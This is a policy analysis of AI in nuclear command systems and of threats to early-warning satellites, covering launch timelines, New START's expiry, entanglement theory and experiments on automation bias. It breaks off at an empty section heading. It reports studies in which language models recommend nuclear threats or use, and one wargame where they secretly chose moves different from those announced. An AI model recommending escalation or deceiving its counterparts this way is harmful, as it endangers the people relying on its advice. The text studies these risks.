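# Bringing AI in nuclear command and threats to satellites into nuclear arms control

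## Nuclear command systems, counterspace weapons and the arms control that remains

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, communication links, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces. All nine nuclear-armed states need some version of it. The American and Russian versions depend partly on satellites, and China is building up its own space-based part.

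Two developments bear on nuclear command systems. Armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence and beginning to use some of it for warning and command. Several states have also acquired counterspace capabilities, which can disrupt, damage or destroy satellites, their ground stations or the links between them. Nuclear arms control does not directly address either development. Since the 1970s, its central agreements have limited the numbers of missiles, bombers and warheads. The last such agreement between the United States and Russia, New START, expired on 5 February 2026.

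### From a missile launch to a launch order

The American nuclear command system is the best-documented example. *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, an Atlantic Council paper (Hays and Mineiro, 2024), describes two requirements it must meet at once. The system must prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the president's authorisation (negative control), and it must ensure that the forces can always carry out an order the president gives (positive control). These requirements can conflict, since a change that helps a genuine order get through quickly may leave less time to catch a mistaken one.

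A missile launched from a silo on another continent would take about thirty minutes to arrive. Governments classify the exact timings of what happens after a launch, so the figures here are rough public estimates.

Within about a minute of launch, infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of the missile's rocket motor. The motor burns for only three to five minutes, and after that the missile is much harder for these sensors to see. The data go to a warning centre, where a crew has two or three minutes to judge whether the signal is real and tell senior commanders how confident it is. Some ten to fifteen minutes after launch, ground radars detect the warheads coming over the horizon. Radar relies on a different physical effect, so a fault or reflection that fools an infrared sensor is unlikely to produce a matching radar track. Hays and Mineiro explain that when the infrared and radar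 data agree, commanders can be highly confident that an attack is under way.

Meanwhile, staff connect the president to senior advisers and may begin moving the president to safety. Sending an order and firing land-based missiles takes perhaps five minutes more, and those missiles have to leave their silos before the incoming warheads land. These steps leave the president about ten of the thirty minutes to hear the briefing, choose an option and give the order. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in ten to fifteen minutes, which would leave almost no time to decide.

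The order then goes out by several routes, including communications satellites and aircraft that serve as command posts in case an attack destroys the ones on the ground. The Navy's E-6B can trail long wire antennas to reach submarines at very low radio frequencies, and its crew can launch land-based missiles from the air. American planners call the part of the network that has to survive a nuclear attack the "thin line".

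The ten-minute window exists because of launch on warning, a policy of being ready to fire after detecting an attack but before it lands. The policy is meant to prevent an enemy from destroying missiles in their silos. A president may still choose to wait, and submarines at sea could retaliate later, but launching on warning is possible only if the warning and the decision together take less time than the incoming missiles' flight. In *The Role of Space Systems in Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), Nivedita Raju and Tytti Erästö of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) attribute this posture to both Russia and the United States. US Strategic Command prefers the term "launch under attack", which implies more certainty that the attack is real.

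China has historically kept its nuclear forces at low readiness, so it has had less need for the minutes that early warning provides. In 2021 the Pentagon claimed that China was moving towards launch on warning, which China rejects. SIPRI suggested that China may have adjusted its alert levels in ways that would let it adopt launch on warning later, without having done so yet.

### Where AI is in use and where it is a plan

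Warning systems have used automation for decades, which makes claims about "AI in nuclear command" hard to assess. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, a piece for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) describes current American early warning as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the results. That description could also fit a system that uses no machine learning.

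There is little evidence that machine learning is already used in NC3. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) give cybersecurity for NC3 networks as an example of work in progress. They also judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

Other projects deal more directly with missile warning. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. According to Agahi, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for tools to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might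 miss. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government also promised "advanced decision support technology" for the next generation of NC3, a term broad enough to include language models or just better display screens.

Other proposed software would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or look for odd sensor readings that point to a broken instrument. The second idea is appealing because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. SIPRI cites estimates that, outside NC3 itself, AI analysis of satellite data could one day allow continuous monitoring of submarine bases and the patrol areas of mobile missiles. Such software would affect what a leader believes during those ten minutes, or how safe a rival thinks its missiles are, even though it would not issue orders.

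Judging by the public evidence, an algorithm that launches weapons by itself is speculation. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found this scenario fairly easy to disavow, though they have not formally renounced it. The nearest historical case is the Soviet Perimeter system of the 1980s, which could pass on launch orders if an attack had cut off the leadership. By most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker, and it followed fixed rules without machine learning. Russia and China publish little about AI in their command systems today, so confident claims about it in either direction are suspect.

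### What the three largest arsenals need satellites for

American NC3 uses satellites to warn of missile launches, communicate, and locate nuclear explosions. Warning comes from the Space-Based Infrared System, which has six satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite stays over the same point on the equator. Further sensors on satellites in highly elliptical orbits give better coverage of the far north. Six Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites provide many of the links for nuclear orders. Other satellites, including those of GPS, carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions.

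American commanders worry about these small numbers. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, called the warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets" in 2017, and the United States has since planned to spread their work over many more satellites in lower orbits. It is also separating nuclear from non-nuclear communications. The warning satellites still serve both nuclear and non-nuclear missions, because they also alert regional missile defences. Specialists call this overlap entanglement.

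Russia uses satellites for the same broad purposes, but with a weaker record. The Soviet Union began deploying warning satellites in the 1970s and seems to have aimed mainly to cover the northern hemisphere. By 2002 the whole warning system, including its radars, had decayed so far that it cast doubt on launch on warning. Russia has since launched a new generation of satellites, but as of 2023 SIPRI judged them less mature than the American system. Satellites are reportedly also part of the network that would carry a Russian launch order, and some analysts think Russia's navigation satellites can detect nuclear explosions, as GPS satellites can.

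China relied on ground radars for early warning until it began developing early-warning satellites, which the Pentagon dates to 2013. The Pentagon estimated in 2022 that China had at least three in orbit. China registers them as communications satellites, and they may serve both purposes. Russia has reportedly been helping China with early warning since 2019.

The loss of warning satellites would therefore hurt the three states differently. American commanders would lose about the first ten minutes of warning and the chance to check one kind of sensor against another. Russian commanders would be in a similar position, though they may have trusted their satellites less. The damage to China would be smaller for now, because its forces have not depended on a decision within minutes, but that would change if China adopted launch on warning.

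### Ways to attack a satellite

SIPRI groups counterspace capabilities by how they work, and the table follows that grouping, with one addition in the last row.

| Capability | How it does harm | Is the harm reversible? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming and spoofing | Noise drowns out a signal, or a false signal misleads the receiver | Yes, it ends when the interference ends | Russia and the United States have used it in conflict |
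| Cyber attack | Intruders disrupt ground stations, user equipment or data links | Often, though malicious code can ruin equipment | Attack on the Viasat network in Europe, February 2022 |
| Laser | Light dazzles or blinds an optical sensor | Dazzling is temporary, blinding is permanent | American test against a satellite in 1997; no known operational weapon |
| Co-orbital satellite | One satellite manoeuvres close to another, then rams it, releases pellets or seizes it | Generally no | Soviet programme; China, Russia and the United States acknowledge none today |
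| Ground-launched missile | An interceptor flies up and collides with the satellite | No, and it scatters debris | China, India, Russia and the United States have destroyed their own satellites |
| Nuclear explosion in orbit | Radiation damages satellites nearby, and some of it lingers and damages others over months | No | American and Soviet tests, ending in 1962 |

So far states have used only the non-destructive methods against one another. Jamming is attractive because it is hard to trace and governments have not agreed when it counts as a use of force. The attack on Viasat, a commercial satellite network, on the day Russia invaded Ukraine interrupted service for the Ukrainian military and knocked more than 5,000 German wind turbines offline. The United States and other governments blamed Russia, which did not claim responsibility.

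However, a reversible attack on a satellite may still affect a crisis in ways that can't be reversed. Ten minutes of jamming leaves a communications satellite in working order, but if a president is trying to reach submarine commanders during those ten minutes, the effect on the decision is much the same as if the satellite had exploded.

Height protects the most important satellites from some of these weapons. Every destructive missile test has hit a target in low orbit, below 2,000 kilometres. The Pentagon sees a Chinese rocket launch in 2013 as a step towards a weapon that could reach geostationary orbit, but SIPRI thought it unlikely that China had a working one. Warning satellites at that height are mainly threatened by jamming, cyber attack and co-orbital satellites. Close approaches are especially awkward because a satellite that can inspect or repair another can also damage it. No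 rule sets a minimum distance between satellites or requires notice of an approach. China has reported fourteen close approaches by American satellites in 2020 and 2021, and Russian and Chinese satellites have also made them.

The United States plans to spread missile warning over many satellites in lower orbits. An attacker would need to hit far more targets, but existing ground-launched missiles could reach some of them, and a nuclear explosion could damage many at once. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 kilometres up, in a test named Starfish Prime, and the radiation disabled several of the few satellites then in orbit. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which Russia denied. Such a weapon would damage everyone's satellites, including the attacker's own, which is a reason to doubt that a state would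 use it except in desperation.

### What New START did, and what ended with it

People use "arms control" for several different instruments. A treaty that limits weapons sets a legally binding ceiling. A confidence-building measure tries to prevent misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, Moscow and Washington warn each other of ballistic missile launches. A posture review is a government's statement of what its nuclear forces are for, and the next government can discard it. The current US administration has not issued one in the usual form. According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026), the Pentagon's defence strategy of January 2026 contained only a brief passage on nuclear forces.

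New START combined a limiting treaty with a good deal of confidence-building. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, it took effect in February 2011, and in 2021 they extended it by the five years it allowed. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) gives the limits for each side:

- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers
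- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not

The last limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large stock of empty launchers and filling them quickly. The warhead total counted the actual number of re-entry vehicles on missiles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, but counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The negotiators accepted a partly fictional total because both sides could apply the counting rule in the same way.

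Twice a year each side declared its totals, including the number of warheads on missiles at each base. Each side also notified the other when a missile moved in or out of deployment. Each could make up to eighteen inspections a year, including up to ten at bases for deployed forces. At these bases, the hosts first had to state how many re-entry vehicles were on each missile. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles. As the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, the hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design if the inspectors could still count them. The inspectors checked only one missile, but the hosts did not know in advance which one it would be, so a false count for any missile risked discovery.

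Between visits, each side monitored the other with satellites and other remote sensors, known as "national technical means". The treaty barred both sides from obstructing them.

Much of this stopped well before the treaty ended. Russia refused to host inspections from 2022, and on 28 February 2023 it told Washington that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response. For 2024 the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but it could not say whether Russia had stayed under 1,550 warheads, and thought it might have slightly exceeded that number for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* takes this as evidence that remote sensing is very capable, since American analysts reached the judgement without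 inspectors. Satellites could rule out a large violation, but inspections were needed to settle whether there had been a small one.

The treaty's expiry in February 2026 ended its legal limits and any obligation to resume inspections and data exchanges. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this left the two countries' strategic forces without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. If both loaded every missile and bomber to capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation thinks this is highly unlikely. In September 2025 Russia had offered to observe the limits informally for a year, without verification, but the United States never formally replied. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov then said that Russia would observe the limits for as long as the United States did.

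By December there were still no negotiations on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference had ended in May without an agreed document, and the Chinese, Russian and American presidents had promised only a "dialogue" on nuclear risks when they met at Shenzhen in November, as the association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported.

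Some older agreements survive. The 1963 test ban forbids nuclear explosions in space, although China never joined it, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids stationing nuclear weapons in orbit. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement. None of these agreements caps an arsenal or mentions AI or jamming.

A new treaty on the model of New START would not fill that gap by itself. Its inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, and the count would stay accurate until a crew did hours of heavy work to change it. But an engineer can replace the software in a warning centre without any visible change, and no government is likely to let a rival examine that software. Jamming also leaves inspectors nothing to count. Satellites are easier to monitor because radars and telescopes track them, but tracking does not reveal whether an approaching satellite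 is there to take photographs or to attack.

Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model can work for three large nuclear powers, but it is more hopeful about AI. It argues that fast technical change and the role of private companies make agreements harder, but that people overstate both problems. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years, and commercial AI already has partly public testing standards that an agreement could refer to. The argument about speed is persuasive, but the one about standards is only partly so, because publishing a standard does not let a rival check whether a secret system meets it. It is therefore an open question whether arrangements designed to count weapons can govern software and behaviour in orbit, and if so, which parts of them would still apply.

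## Tracing how AI and satellite attacks could lead to nuclear use

Officials who want rules for AI in command systems or for attacks on satellites need to know which chain of events the rules should break. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so past cases offer little help. The evidence consists of reasoning about how one event could lead to the next, a few attacks on warning radars in recent wars, and experiments with people and with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. This evidence is much stronger for some links in the chain than for others.

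### How AI could contribute to a launch

The most direct route to nuclear use begins with a false warning. Machine-learning software learns to recognise missile launches from examples. No state has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile at an enemy, so the examples have to come from tests, space launches and simulations. An unusual rocket or a broken sensor might produce data unlike any of these examples, and the software could still label it an attack with high confidence. The crew would pass the warning up, and the president would have ten minutes to decide how to respond.

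An enemy could also cause a false warning on purpose. Russian experts writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2017) thought nuclear command systems were probably too isolated and well protected for a cyber attack to succeed. They were more worried about the radio links that control early-warning satellites. They wrote that an attacker who used those links to create a false warning could start an unintended nuclear war.

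A false warning does no harm if somebody catches it, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, makes people less likely to do so. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong output, for example by confirming a launch that did not happen. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can also be deadly. The paper gives the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

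AI can speed up a conventional war, even though it doesn't make missiles fly faster. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used a targeting system called Maven to get information in minutes that used to take hours or days. A country facing an enemy that works at this speed has less time between noticing an offensive and losing its radars and command posts. Its leaders might plan to decide faster whether to use nuclear weapons, or authorize commanders in advance to fire them. No public evidence shows that a government has done either because of AI, so this path is still conjecture.

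Software could also narrow a leader's options. A president with ten minutes to decide will probably choose from the list that staff present. If an AI drafts that list and leaves out waiting or calling the other leader, the president may not think to ask for those options. This arrangement could still satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop, because a person would make the decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven nuclear-armed states that have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but points out that language models may still influence the assessments and options those humans receive.

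The last path can begin without an alarm. States put missiles on trucks and submarines so that some will survive an attack. Hersman, Younis and colleagues describe predictive technologies that could help a state anticipate the movements of an enemy's forces. A government that thinks AI has given its rival this ability may send its missiles out of their garrisons early in a crisis, and the rival may take the movement for preparation to attack. This can happen even if the AI does not work. The government's belief is hard for arms control to address, because a state can't easily prove that it lacks a piece of software.

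### Acton's account of entanglement

Attacks on satellites could lead to nuclear use even if nobody intended it. James Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, gives the standard account in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). He considers a conventional war between the United States and either China or Russia, in which one side attacks the other's satellites or radars to gain an advantage in the fighting. Because these also serve the victim's nuclear forces, the attack weakens those forces too. Acton calls this an "incidental attack".

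In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) gives four reasons why incidental attacks are becoming more likely and more damaging. Conventional, cyber and anti-satellite weapons have improved. The United States relies more on equipment with both nuclear and conventional uses, and China and Russia probably do too. The United States eliminated backup systems after the Cold War to save money. All three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on command systems.

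In *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, a study for US Strategic Command, Bahney and Péczeli (2021) argue that cyber and counterspace attacks would tempt leaders before a war had properly begun, because the public would not see them, they could be reversible, and they need not kill anyone directly. A leader could use one to show resolve while gaining a military advantage.

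Acton describes three ways an incidental attack could lead to nuclear use and illustrates them in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, a Belfer Center summary for policymakers.

**Misinterpreted warning.** Suppose Russia is firing conventional missiles at targets in Europe and American defences are intercepting them. Russia attacks the American early-warning system to weaken those defences. Washington sees the system failing and concludes that Russia is clearing the way for limited nuclear strikes on the United States.

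**Crisis instability** arises when the victim of an attack fears for its own nuclear weapons. American forces might attack Chinese air-defence radars that protect both nuclear and conventional forces, and China might take this for the start of a campaign to disarm it. It could then use nuclear weapons, though Acton thinks nuclear threats are more likely. It could also disperse its mobile missiles, which the United States might misread. The pressure would be greater if China had adopted launch on warning, because without early warning it might lose the chance to fire.

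American plans for nuclear war include trying to limit the damage to the United States. Commanders could attempt this only with satellites and other sensors that find mobile missiles and guide missile defences. If China began to disable these systems, Washington could fear that by the time the war turned nuclear it would be too late to limit the damage. It might then decide to act sooner, even if it did not think a nuclear strike was coming.

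Some readers took the damage-limitation argument to mean that the United States could disarm China or Russia. Acton later added a preface saying that such an operation would almost certainly fail. The danger is that leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they may not know how poor it is. AI and satellite attacks also make each other more dangerous. Software that seemed able to find mobile missiles would make damage limitation look more feasible. The United States would then have more to lose from an attack on its satellites, and China would have more reason to fear those satellites while they were working.

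Cyber operations add another difficulty because the people running a warning network may be unable to tell whether an intruder is spying by copying data or preparing to shut the network down.

Acton thinks Washington might respond by threatening nuclear use, or by bombing anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or Russia, which would widen the war. If it did use nuclear weapons, he thinks it would more likely do so in a limited way, to frighten the other side into backing down, than go straight to a large strike. Governments have also added to the danger with their own threats. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States threatened to consider a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems, and in its 2020 nuclear policy, Russia made a similar threat about attacks on sites that its nuclear response depends on.

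### The case against entanglement

Kroenig and Massa (2021) argue in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* that the danger is largely imaginary. Theories of entanglement, they say, depend on the idea of "use it or lose it", in which a leader who expects to lose nuclear weapons fires them first. They reply that such a leader can also negotiate, fight on with conventional forces, send submarines to sea or surrender, and that firing first at a country that can retaliate would bring on the nuclear attack the leader was trying to avoid. They also find no instance of nuclear escalation from entanglement in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the rivalry between India and Pakistan. They suggest that mixing nuclear and conventional forces may even help keep the peace, since it gives an attacker more targets to destroy.

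This argument is strong against the idea that a leader would calmly choose a large nuclear first strike. It is weaker against the danger of misinterpreted warning, because a leader who thinks nuclear missiles are already on their way is no longer choosing between war and restraint. Some of the alternatives that Kroenig and Massa list, such as nuclear alerts and veiled threats, are also steps in Acton's account. Kroenig and Massa accept that placing forces on alert or delegating launch authority could plausibly cause an accident. They write mainly about missiles and aircraft that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Bahney and Péczeli partly agree with them about these weapons, and see shared command systems as the greater risk.

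The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks, because none of those cases involved an attack on a nuclear power's warning satellites. Warning radars have been attacked more recently. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck Russian early-warning radar sites at Armavir and Orsk. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang 2024) reports that they damaged at least one antenna and that American officials feared Russia would misread the attack. *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (Acton 2024) describes the damage at Armavir as severe. But in Angry Planet's *Nuclear Warning Signs in Russia’s War on Ukraine*, Acton said that the attack was a bad idea but probably would not lead to nuclear war, and it did not.

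In 2026 Iran hit a large American early-warning radar in Qatar at the start of its war with the United States and Israel. Satellite images show damage to at least one of the radar's three faces, according to TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. That attack did not lead to nuclear use either.

So damaging a warning radar is not enough to cause a nuclear crisis. But neither Ukraine nor Iran has nuclear weapons, so Moscow and Washington had little reason to expect the attacker to follow up with a nuclear strike. Neither case shows what would happen if China or Russia disabled American warning satellites during a war.

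### A worked example

The effect of losing satellites is easier to see with some invented numbers. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in any given hour is 1 in a million, and radars and satellites each detect 99% of attacks. In an hour without an attack, radars raise a false alarm 1 time in 10,000 and satellites 1 time in 1,000. A country would then have about one false radar alarm and nine false satellite alarms a year.

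Now the radar raises an alarm, and the crew has no satellite data. In 100 million hours there would be about 100 attacks. The radar would detect 99 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its roughly 10,100 alarms would be real. Nearly all of a very reliable sensor's alarms can be false if the event it detects is rare enough.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in one step:

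$$\text{odds after the alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no attack})}$$

The fraction is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900 for the radar and 0.99/0.001 = 990 for the satellites. If the radar's errors are independent of the satellites' errors, the crew can multiply by both fractions.

| What the crew knows | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
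| Radar alarm; satellites working and silent | 0.000001 × 9,900 × (0.01/0.999) ≈ 0.0001 | about 0.01% |
| Radar alarm; no satellite data | 0.000001 × 9,900 ≈ 0.01 | about 1% |
| Both alarms, with independent errors | 0.000001 × 9,900 × 990 ≈ 9.8 | about 91% |
| Radar alarm; satellites lost, and leaders now think an attack 100 times likelier | 0.0001 × 9,900 ≈ 1 | about 50% |

While the satellites work and detect no attack, the radar alarm is almost certainly false, with a 0.01% chance that it signals a real attack. Losing the satellites removes that evidence and raises the chance to 1%. If leaders also take the loss as a sign that an attack is coming, the chance rises to 50%, although the radar fault is the same.

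The hundredfold increase, which represents misinterpreted warning, is the number most open to argument. Losing a satellite is strong evidence of a coming nuclear attack only if satellites seldom fail or are attacked for other reasons. Suppose leaders think there is an even chance that their enemy would attack the satellites to help its conventional forces, even without planning a nuclear attack. The loss can then at most double the odds of a nuclear attack, and the radar alarm brings the probability to about 2%. This is why Acton puts so much weight on teaching officials about incidental attacks. In a real war, however, leaders would start from a much higher estimate than 1 in a million, so each alarm would leave them more convinced that a nuclear attack was coming.

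AI could also undermine the 91% figure, which holds only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently. At the invented rates, both would then raise a false alarm in the same hour about once in 1,100 years. Suppose engineers build one AI model to interpret both radar and satellite data. The sensors still rely on different physics, but the model may have learned to treat a faint satellite signal as a launch whenever the radar shows something odd, or a faulty update may affect how it processes data from both sensors.

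If half of the radar's false alarms now come with a false satellite alarm, the satellite alarm adds almost no evidence of an attack. The probability of an attack when both alarms sound falls from 91% to about 2%. Even if the model produced a false double alarm just once in a million hours, the probability would be about 47%.

The screen would look the same in all these cases, so a crew that had learned to trust two agreeing sensors would still think an attack was about 91% likely. The combined model might also make fewer errors overall than the two separate systems, so an ordinary accuracy test could make it look like an improvement. Engineers would have to test how often its errors coincide, which is difficult with events that should happen only once in centuries.

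### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias has the best experimental support of the AI mechanisms. It has already caused harm in other fields. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives examples that range from false legal accusations to deaths. Researchers have studied the bias much less in soldiers.

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. Each cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier survey in nine countries.

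In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, the rates were about 18% and 8%. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them.

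Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment can't show that it does. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people became familiar with AI in between. Michael Horowitz, one of the three researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. The number of trials is close to the number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include cases where people kept an answer because the AI agreed with it.

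The AI in the cadets' experiment was wrong about half the time, while a real missile-warning system would be right almost always. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the machine is consistently accurate. A crew whose software had correctly reported no attack for thousands of hours might therefore do worse than 8%. But a warning crew works as a team and has more than one sensor to consult. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, such as missing a fault because no alarm had sounded.

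### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Other experiments test what the AI itself recommends. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the one announced. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was accidental.

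Claude used nuclear weapons, at least tactical ones, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's accident rule escalated a less extreme action it had picked. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it won 75% of the time and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. The deadline meant that a losing player was about to run out of chances. That is closer to "use it or lose it" or to Acton's damage-limitation window than to shortened decision time, because a model had as long to work on its last turn as on its first. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something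 else in those scenarios may have caused part of the change.

In a benchmark published in August 2026, Jensen and colleagues asked much simpler questions many more times. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country involved and adding sentences about the threat. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model had to choose whether to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

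Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of the answers to these scenarios recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Almost all of these recommended threats, and fewer than 2% of any model's answers recommended nuclear use. The average rate was 31% when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

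The most useful result for an official is that the models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers to the same escalation prompt matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness. A developer could make the answers more repeatable by changing that setting, but this would not make the advice better.

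Nuclear use was common in Payne's games and very rare in the benchmark, partly because of how it was counted. Payne counted a game if a model used a nuclear weapon on any turn, and games lasted about sixteen turns on average. Even a 2% chance per turn would add up to more than 25% over sixteen turns. A large gap remains, but the tasks also differed. Payne's models were competing to win, had a history of threats and betrayals with the same opponent, and could choose among many kinds of nuclear action, while the models in the benchmark answered a single question. How readily a language model recommends nuclear weapons therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, so it is risky to generalise from either experiment to a military system.

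Neither experiment can show how likely a real command system is to cause a nuclear war. No government is known to have given a language model authority to launch weapons, and a model in a text game has no sensors, staff or procedures. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same test to human experts, so it isn't clear that people would have been more restrained. The results also apply only to the versions tested, and AI laboratories replace their models within months.

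Text games are still useful for finding faults. If a model changes its advice when asked the same question again, officials have a good reason not to rely on it in a crisis, however different the real system may be. To learn whether the model would change a human decision, researchers would have to compare how officers handle the same crisis with and without its help. Jensen and colleagues recommend such research and say developers should also test the complete system they plan to use, with its own instructions, documents and tools.

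### The case that AI could reduce the danger

AI might also make nuclear war less likely. Better software could filter out false missile tracks, detect a failing sensor and give leaders clearer information sooner. Armed forces have good reason to be careful, since a mistake could destroy their own country.

The claim about false alarms is a good one. Suppose, using the invented numbers, that AI cut the satellites' false alarms from 1 in 1,000 hours to 1 in 10,000. The country would have about one false satellite alarm a year, down from nine. When both sensors raised an alarm, the probability of a real attack would rise from 91% to 99%, provided that their errors stayed independent. But each remaining false alarm would be more convincing, and the crew would have less practice in rejecting them. Still, the crew would have to become ten times as likely to accept a false satellite alarm to cancel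 out the benefit. That seems unlikely with good training, so such software would probably help.

It is hard to know whether the software is that good. Engineers can measure how often it raises false alarms in ordinary conditions, but not how it would perform in a war, with jammed signals, missing satellites and an enemy trying to deceive it.

AI could save less time than its supporters may hope. If software did the warning crew's two or three minutes of work instantly, the president would have twelve or thirteen minutes to decide instead of ten. The extra minutes would help only if commanders left them to the president. Abandoning plans to launch on warning would remove the need to decide within minutes, and Acton argues that even putting less emphasis on such plans would reduce the risk from incidental attacks.

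Longer-term warning offers more time. Hersman and colleagues suggest that predictive technologies might reveal an enemy's intention to start a conflict before early-warning satellites would detect anything. If a government had watched a rival's forces for days and seen no preparations, it would have more reason to doubt a sudden alarm. But the same surveillance could also help the government target the rival's forces, which could frighten the rival.

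Scharre and Depp found that nuclear uses of AI were a low priority at the Pentagon, which is some evidence of caution. But governments are likely to be most careful about the launch decision and less careful about software that summarises intelligence or drafts options, because those tasks look like office work. Kahn and colleagues warn that an armed force could also write procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Training individual officers to resist automation bias would not solve that problem, because they would be following orders.

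## Setting national policy through posture reviews

A warning crew's procedures determine whether it may overrule its software, and those procedures follow from national policy. In the United States, the main public statement of that policy has been the Nuclear Posture Review. Every administration from Bill Clinton's to Joe Biden's completed one. Donald Trump's second administration has chosen a smaller, classified review, so the latest public review dates from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

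### From a president's order to plans and budgets

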